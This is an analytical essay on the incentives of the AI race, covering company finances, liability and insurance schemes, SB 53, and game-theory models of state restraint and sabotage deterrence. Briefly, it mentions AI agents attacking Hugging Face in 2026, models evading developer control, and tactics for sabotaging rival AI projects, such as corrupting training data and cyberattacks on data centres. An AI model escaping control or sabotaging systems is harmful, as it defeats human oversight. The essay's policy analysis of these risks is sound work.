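Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). More than half of that came in the third quarter. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier.

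Anthropic's listing on 19 November was the largest stock market debut on record. Together with a private sale of shares to companies such as Google and Nvidia, it raised more than $107 billion. The company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake that Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) values at nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

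OpenAI's finances are harder to check because it hasn't listed its shares. According to The Paypers, an unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

Valued at $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would fall between the two thresholds in the earlier example, so it would delay under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. It might not delay even under negligence, because much of its market value consists of expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out before victims received anything.

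High spending makes it harder for a company to delay. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 150% of its revenue, according to Trout. The industry has since begun building data centres and other infrastructure at a cost of trillions of dollars, and Ya Libnan reports that investors worry that this may not be feasible. A company with such commitments needs rapid growth to pay for them. Trout adds that a start-up that stops growing may lose its backers and have to close or sell itself to owners who want to go faster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This makes it easier for them to choose to delay, but the company would still have to fund the delay.

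The possible future rewards are much larger. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts the yearly value of the world's labour at $60 trillion. If one company supplied AI labour at 20% of the human cost and won a quarter of the market, it would earn 5% of that total, or $3 trillion a year. He thinks money on this scale explains why American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures, such as tighter controls on chip exports. He calls this a trap, because people will struggle to put any limits on such a "glittering prize".

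Quartz remarked that Amodei delivered his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". The conclusion that nobody can stop AI is convenient for someone who sells it. But Amodei was also lobbying for some of the restraints that had failed. His view of what is possible has changed too. In January he called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and by November he was proposing laws to control its pace, though he still opposed a pause.

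### The replacement argument

In the January essay, Amodei also wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This is the factual part of a common defence of building it, "If we do not build it, someone less careful will." The defence holds only if the company makes the outcome safer by taking part than by staying out. For that to be true, its rivals must be ready to build most of what it would have built, it must be more careful than they are, and its extra care must reduce the danger by more than any speed it adds to the race increases it.

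Suppose the first company to build superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. With only careless companies in the race, the risk is 20%. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 15%. But the new competitor may also hurry the others, leaving everyone less time for safety work. If that raises each company's risk by a third, the overall risk returns to 20%, and if it raises them by more, the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely by joining.

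Anthropic's history shows how concern about safety can lead people to build AI. Its founders left OpenAI because they worried that the company was not on course to develop AI safely. Anthropic released Claude in early 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the two companies have competed closely ever since, as WGCU recounts. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but it also gave OpenAI a strong rival. Nobody can know how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, so the net effect is unknown.

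Every new entrant can claim to be more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. Companies that underestimate the risk are also more likely to launch. Suppose ten companies estimate the risk of launching the same kind of system, the true figure is 5%, and each will launch if its own estimate is below 2%. Even if their estimates are right on average, any company that launches will have badly underestimated the risk. Economists call this selection effect the winner's curse, and Trout lists it, along with overconfident founders, among the reasons to expect a young industry to take too little care.

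The argument is weakest for the company in the lead. If it is six months ahead and stops, the others still need six months to reach the same point, and people can use that time. Even if the others would be "nearly as fast", stopping would still cause some delay. If a year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as the rough guess quoted earlier has it, six months would lower it by half a point. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a rule that binds every company, because no company would be left to take the place of one that holds back. Amodei replies that authoritarian countries would keep going, which moves the problem from companies to states.

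### A race to the bottom or to the top

Competition makes companies safer when customers notice the difference. Chatbots that invent facts annoy the people who pay for them, so a developer that solved the problem would win business. Trout argues that competition doesn't reward protection against rare disasters in the same way, because customers can't see it and a company may go bankrupt before the protection proves useful. Safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company has a reason to spend less on safety research than would be best for all of them, and one that spends more may fall behind.

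Trout's evidence includes press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, though the survey measured opinions about the whole field, not company spending. This evidence suggests neglect of safety but doesn't show how much of that neglect competition caused. It also predates the incidents of 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work.

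Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is real, but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He expects that if one company shows a responsible practice is possible and attracts talented people by doing so, others will copy it. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He also expects other developers to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. In Trout's account this spillover discourages investment, but it is part of Amodei's plan.

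His evidence is a recruiter's impression, and he gives no count of practices or companies. thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, and that this praise could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. The method probably works best for practices that are visible and easy to adopt, since a rival has less reason to copy one that would delay its progress by months.

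OpenAI has copied at least one of Anthropic's commitments, which is to host embedded evaluators. These are outside testers who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. According to thezvi, neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets.

Amodei acknowledges that his "race to the top" strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic's example draws others into the race to build more capable AI as well as the race to the top, and that this is a poor bargain if the safety standard at the "top" is still too low. Since Amodei says the strategy also works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead, the need to set an example doesn't by itself justify trying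 to lead.

### Fines under California's SB 53

Laws can change the calculation by making dangerous choices more expensive. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

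- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form and lawful activity by the federal government.

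These figures set only the minimum harm that counts as catastrophic under the law, so an accident that killed 51 people and one that killed everyone would both qualify. Gradual disempowerment probably wouldn't qualify, because it involves no single incident.

Under SB 53, companies that break their own published plans face fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in that much roughly every 12 minutes. The fines penalise poor planning and reporting, and victims can still sue for the harm itself. Most of the pressure from SB 53 is likely to come from its disclosure requirements.

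### Making companies pay for accidents

Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove that a developer was careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence and experts disagree about proper care. It would also discourage companies from launching systems that are too dangerous even with reasonable care, which a negligence rule does not. thezvi quotes Amodei as preferring to keep the existing approach, in which companies pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and to add safety regulation. Under either rule, the most a company can pay is what it has.

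Punitive damages for near misses could get round this limit. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a moderate accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should charge the developer for the larger risk as well as the actual harm. If there are 100 such near misses for every $10 trillion disaster, a $100 billion penalty for each near miss would add up to the full cost of the disaster, and the $500 billion company could pay each penalty. In the earlier example, the $10 billion delay would then save the company about $50 billion in expected penalties, so it would delay.

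Penalising companies for near misses works only if near misses are common and courts can recognise them. With fewer than 20 near misses for each disaster, the penalty would exceed everything the company owned. A court would also have to decide how bad the accident could have been, and nobody agrees on that figure. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did little damage, but experts could argue for years about how close they came to doing more. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. Heavy penalties might also encourage companies to hide their near misses.

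### Insurance

Ordinary insurance covers many small AI accidents but hardly any large ones. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as chatbots giving false information. This coverage may be shrinking, since a trade publication reported in November 2025 that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for each claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Insurers also exclude risks they can't price, so the lack of coverage doesn't mean that they expect a catastrophe.

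A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that the result depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can, they will charge careless companies more, and a fully insured company will take the right amount of care. If they can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but checking whether an AI developer has trained a model well is much harder.

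The sums are also too small. Requiring the $500 billion company to carry another $20 billion of cover would raise its benefit from the delay only from $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion. Trout hopes that insurers would do more good as private regulators, by inspecting companies, setting minimum standards and paying for safety research. An insurer that covered every leading developer would lose money whichever of them had an accident, so it would have no reason to help one win the race. Trout therefore favours one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and would bar companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Precautions against insurable disasters might also reduce the risk of extinction, if the two have similar causes. But insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or made only superficial checks, and insurers have little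 experience of AI accidents.

### Pooled cover on the nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, since no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with public cover, both backed by the federal government. Every reactor operator must now also contribute, up to a fixed amount, after a large accident at any reactor. If 100 operators each owed $150 million, for example, they would contribute $15 billion in total. The law also caps the industry's total liability.

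In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a version for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of critical accidents, up to a cap, and victims could claim only from the developers, not from other companies in the supply chain. The cap and the single route for claims would make the risk easier to insure and keep premiums affordable. A shared pool would also give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

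However, the cap limits what the companies owe without reducing the possible harm. If five AI developers each owed up to $20 billion, the pool would cover 1% of a $10 trillion disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that people might disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known operator, whereas an AI accident might involve one company's model, another company's software and a criminal in a third country.

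Nobody can collect the money after an existential catastrophe, but it could be collected in advance. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and spend the money on safety. In the earlier example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $100 billion without the delay and $50 billion with it, so a delay costing $10 billion would save the company $50 billion in premiums. The premium would also stop any launch that was worth less to the company than the harm it was expected to cause.

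To set the premium, the government would need to estimate the worst case. If it valued the disaster at $1,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the premium without the delay would be $10 trillion. No company could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban. A country that charged such premiums would also slow down its own companies while foreign ones carried on.

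## Does a loss that everyone would share make rival states hold back?

No authority can charge governments for the danger they create, as a government can charge its own companies, so any restraint between states has to come from their own interests. A company's loss stops at bankruptcy, but human extinction would destroy the state that caused it along with all its rivals. That seems to give every government a strong reason not to race, though a government might race anyway if it feared something else more or didn't believe in the danger.

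### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Promises don't help, because each player gains by breaking them.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to do what the other does. In the story behind the second name, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter waits for the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and otherwise goes after the hare. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, since neither player gains by changing course alone. Players who trust each other to hold back therefore have no temptation to race.

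Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. A lone racer gets 100 and its rival gets nothing, unless disaster strikes, which has a 5% chance. If both race, each gets 50, but the chance of disaster rises to 8% because both cut corners. A disaster costs each state L, whoever caused it. The expected results are:

- for a lone racer, 0.95 × 100 − 0.05L
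- for a state that holds back while its rival races, −0.05L
- for each of two racers, 0.92 × 50 − 0.08L

| Loss from disaster (L) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | −5 | 38 | Race |
| 1,200 | 50 | 35 | −60 | −50 | Do what the rival does |
| 2,000 | 50 | −5 | −100 | −114 | Hold back |
| 1,200, with a tenth of the risk | 50 | 93.5 | −6 | 40 | Race |

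With a shared loss L of 100, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once L passes 900, they are in an assurance game, and once it passes about 1,533, each should hold back even if the other doesn't. So a large enough shared loss can remove the temptation to race, even without a treaty or any concern for the other side.

In the last row, the states believe the risks are 0.5% and 0.8%. Racing is then best again at an L of 1,200, and L would have to exceed 9,900 before either state wanted to hold back. A state that puts the risk at zero, or rounds small probabilities down to zero, will race however large L is, so an open-ended loss favours restraint only where the people in charge believe in the risk.

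A sceptical state can lead a cautious one to race. If L is 1,200 and only one state accepts the higher risk figures, the sceptic races and the cautious state, seeing this, should race too. If L is 2,000, the cautious state should hold back even though the sceptic races. Holding back would reduce the chance of disaster from 8% to 5%, but the cautious state would still face most of the danger and would get nothing if the race went well.

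In the assurance game, states also need less trust in each other as the loss grows. At an L of 1,000, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 76% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 40% at 1,200 and 14% at 1,400.

### Whether restraint makes a difference

These results depend on the second racer adding to the danger. If the chance of disaster were 5% whether one state raced or both did, a state whose rival was already racing would face the same expected loss from disaster whether or not it raced. L would not affect its decision, and racing would always be worth 47.5 more than holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI and reaches a similar result, in which rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe is.

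A more hopeful model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* It has two states, one of which may be ahead, and each can pause or race. Pausing removes the risk from that state's own project, while racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They express the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Depending on that cost and on how far ahead the leader is, they find four situations:

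- Both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and value the cost of catastrophe below the danger of letting the other win.
- Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race, as in the assurance game.
- The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Both pause, whatever the other does.

The third situation can't arise between the equal states in the table if they share the same beliefs. Where it does arise, a leader can't count on the laggard to follow its example, since slowing down gives the laggard a chance to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. So does moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, because it leaves both sides unsure that a sprint would succeed.

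The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. But the difference between the hopeful and bleak results comes from how much of the danger a state removes by stopping when its rival carries on, not from optimism about people. Nobody has measured that reduction in danger for AI.

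### More rivals and more information

Governments choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can go faster by giving up safety. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

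A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each settles on a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or on full safety if that exceeds 1. The following risks of disaster assume that µ is 2 and e is 1.

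| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk here because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous. Information also adds risk, because a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. Halving the enmity between five fully informed teams lowers the risk from 67% to 45%.

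Armstrong and colleagues limit the loss by assuming that a disaster can never be worse than the total victory of a hated rival. Their race therefore resembles the first row of the two-state table, where disaster is about as bad as losing. Their model shows how competition reduces safety when the players see the loss as bounded, but it can't show what players would do if they thought everything was at stake.

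Secrecy is not always safer, either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study whether rivals can see each other stop. In their model, which they note may also apply to states, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as the leader advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm compares how much another step would add to its profits with the chance that the step causes a disaster. If a month's work would add 3% to all future profits, the firm continues when the chance of disaster is 2% but would rather stop when it is 4%, even if its rival's technology were frozen.

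Suppose both firms have reached that point and each can see immediately whether the other has stopped. If one stops, the other has no reason to continue alone, so it stops too. Each knows this in advance, so neither goes further. But if news of a stop arrives slowly, the firm that stops first may fall behind while its rival continues, and the race can sustain itself until disaster.

Restraint also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Both firms race until disaster strikes if the suspicion is strong, but two sensible firms will almost certainly stop if it is weak. In between, either outcome is possible, and detecting more quickly whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself.

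The two models are compatible if we distinguish between knowing how close a rival is to winning, which can push a state to hurry, and knowing whether the rival has stopped, which can let the state slow down. An inspection that confirmed that a rival had stopped without revealing its technical progress would provide most of the benefit, if inspectors could design one.

### An experiment on shared loss

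In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when they face a shared loss. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a larger sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

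In the simplest version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. In other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the number of chips needed was random, between 100 and 200, or both were random. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
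| The number of chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. Only 4 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and none had a better chance than 20%. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

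If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can save €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips, which makes this an assurance game. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the same chip, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

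A narrower range would have helped. If the threshold lay between 145 and 155, each chip in that range would reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, and buying it would be worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg later found, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that cooperation succeeds when the range is small and fails when it is large. A later review of such experiments, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that even an uncertain threshold is better than none.

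Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it, so a race to superintelligence looks more like the versions that failed. Governments could agree on a limit, such as a score on a test. But crossing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so a state that thinks the real danger lies further on would still have a reason to cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a limit set by science because a political one would not have been credible.

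The experiment doesn't rule out cooperation when the loss is open-ended, since the players could lose at most €20. With the same prices and the same range of thresholds, a loss above €95 would have made even an expensive chip worth buying once the group was within the range. A player who expected the others to buy nothing would still have had no reason to start, so cooperation would have depended on the players trusting each other to buy chips. This agrees with a theoretical result in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When avoiding the threshold brings a large enough net benefit, treaties can work because "nature herself enforces an agreement".

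Two groups of students failed even though they knew everything, and in both cases a single player had contributed much less than promised.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single well-meaning actor can also cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth judges that the benefits are greater and goes ahead, which affects all twenty. The unilateralist's curse, like the winner's curse among AI companies, makes such groups act too often because the most optimistic member decides.

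Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action would do good. With two independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29%. With four it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. If people understood the harm less well, so that the typical error was 2, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead would be 77%. An open-ended harm is likely to produce such wide disagreement, because there are no past cases to correct an optimist.

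The curse differs from a prisoner's dilemma because nobody in it is selfish, so making governments care more about humanity would not remove it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone. Actors could share and discuss their evidence, leave the decision to the group, or require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the action's value is positive, but each of four actors should do so only if its estimate is above 1.

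The same reasoning applies to blocking. If every country must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic one decides, so a good agreement may fail. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle more broadly, citing its proponents' concession that the historical record doesn't support it. People who acted without general consent have done a great deal of good. This is a sensible defence of taking chances when others can reverse the result, but sometimes they can't. An Australian landowner released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, and the country could not get rid of their descendants. Relying on one government's judgement is much harder to defend if a mistake could end in extinction.

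### Winning the race

Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A government could follow this strategy even if it thought AI was dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a fatal loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A government with these beliefs will choose to build, because 10% is the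 smaller risk.

The example works because it treats China's 20% as fixed. The comparison changes if an American project makes a Chinese one more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing encourages opponents to race, and that supporters of racing overestimate the benefit of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

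Keeping an AI project secret can also make it harder to finish first. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can spy on an American project, it can steal the results and keep up, but if it can't, it may attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid both problems only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. The project's huge data centres would probably give China some idea of its progress. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

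### Threatening rivals' projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that discouraged nuclear war. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

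Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might first spy on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and wider threats would come last. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this situation already exists, but that states should make it safer by agreeing on what each step means, putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

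This strategy is attractive because it doesn't rely on anyone fearing a loss of control. In the two-state model with L at 100, a lone racer expects 90, so the shared loss doesn't deter it. If sabotage had at least a 45% chance of working and would leave the racer with nothing, the racer would expect less than 50 and should hold back.

The state making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. Suppose sabotage works 60% of the time and restores the 50 that the saboteur would get from joint restraint. Sabotage then raises its expected payoff from −5 to 28, a gain of 33. If sabotage also carried a 4% chance of a war in which the saboteur lost 1,000, the expected loss of 40 would exceed that gain, and the threat would be a bluff. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, has set out changes that he thinks the scheme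 needs to meet the conditions for deterrence.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival would have to detect a dangerous AI project before it succeeded and distinguish it from ordinary commercial work. This was already hard in 2025, and it became harder as companies began using the models they sell to help design the next ones, because the same data centre can serve customers and speed up research. A state therefore risks attacking a business if it strikes too early and failing to stop the project if it waits.

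Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. They want it to push states towards inspections and a slower, more open path to advanced AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

### Treating the race as self-defeating

The belief that superintelligence would overpower any army makes racing to build it attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if this belief is true, losing control of a superintelligence would be fatal to the state that built it. A system so far ahead of its rivals would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to make it safe. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed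 to protect.

They conclude that the states are in a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be useful even if they missed many violations.

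That low figure depends on a joint race being almost as bad as defeat. In the two-state model with L at 1,200, holding back alone is only slightly worse than joining the race, and a state needs to be 40% confident that its rival will hold back. If it considered defeat as bad as disaster, it would need to be about 99% confident. It would still prefer joint restraint, but almost any doubt would lead it to race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this attitude, and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". So people who agree that the situation is an assurance game can still disagree about whether a treaty would hold, depending on how bad they think defeat is compared with the dangers of the race.

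Katzke and Futerman also assume that a project to build superintelligence would be separate from the civilian economy. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military systems are so alike. Commercial frontier AI has grown since they wrote, which makes it harder to treat superintelligence as a separate case. This weakens their argument in the same way it weakens deterrence.

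### What the two governments said in September 2026

The model's case for restraint assumes that both governments believe in the risk and prefer joint restraint to a race. President Trump's remarks in late September 2026 gave little sign of either. He promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. The American side called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, although Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the other term.

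Trump's remarks are consistent with thinking the risk is small, but also with fearing it while being sure that China will race, or with wanting to bargain. China's agreement to talk is similarly ambiguous, since a state can talk while it races. An offer to hold back if rivals do the same would be more informative, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to keep one. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic came close to such an offer in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Trump's reported remarks contained no such condition.

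Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the risk is spreading, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a small group of officials decides whether to race, and public surveys are weak evidence of what those officials think.

Public remarks can also change a rival's best choice, whatever the speaker privately believes. In the two-state model with L at 1,200, each state should hold back if it sees at least a 40% chance that its rival will. If an American promise not to slow down lowered China's estimate of that chance from 50% to 30%, China's best choice would switch from holding back to racing, even if its leaders feared disaster as much as before.

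## Has restraint on other dangerous technologies worked?

In the two-state model, a large enough shared loss removes the incentive to race. Scientists and governments have several times tried to hold back a technology that frightened them, and their record is a rough test of that result. They have succeeded most often when they gave up little by holding back. Fear of an open-ended harm has sometimes led to restraint, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from turning smallpox into a weapon.

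### Seven attempts

| Attempt | Bound on the harm | What restraint cost | Who had to agree | Checks on compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The number of bombs, which could grow | The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb project | Mainly two rival powers | International ownership and inspection | No agreement, and a Soviet test in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of warheads and of states that hold them | The option of building a bomb | About 190 states | Inspectors audit nuclear material | Nine nuclear-armed states |
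| Asilomar moratorium, 1974–75 | Unknown at the time | A delay to some experiments | A small number of laboratories | Peer pressure | The halt held, and safety rules replaced it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None known for contagious agents | Weapons of doubtful military value | All states, above all the United States and the Soviet Union | None | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The ozone layer recovers over decades | Cheap chemicals that had substitutes | A few large producers, then every state | Reporting and measurements of the air | Almost complete success |
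| Heritable human gene editing, since 2015 | Each edit affects one family line | A technique that few couples need | Scientists, clinics and national governments | National laws | Three known births and a prison sentence |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | None known | A research goal of a few laboratories | A small field, which may grow | Conditions on grants | Nobody is known to have made one |

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto over punishments. Each side's order of events required the other to trust it. Although many of the scientists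 who had built the bomb thought an arms race could destroy civilisation, the two countries didn't reach an agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less. Five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members agreed not to build any. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Giving up the option was easier for Japan, West Germany and other allies of the United States because they had American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

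The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Compliance was also unusually easy to check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

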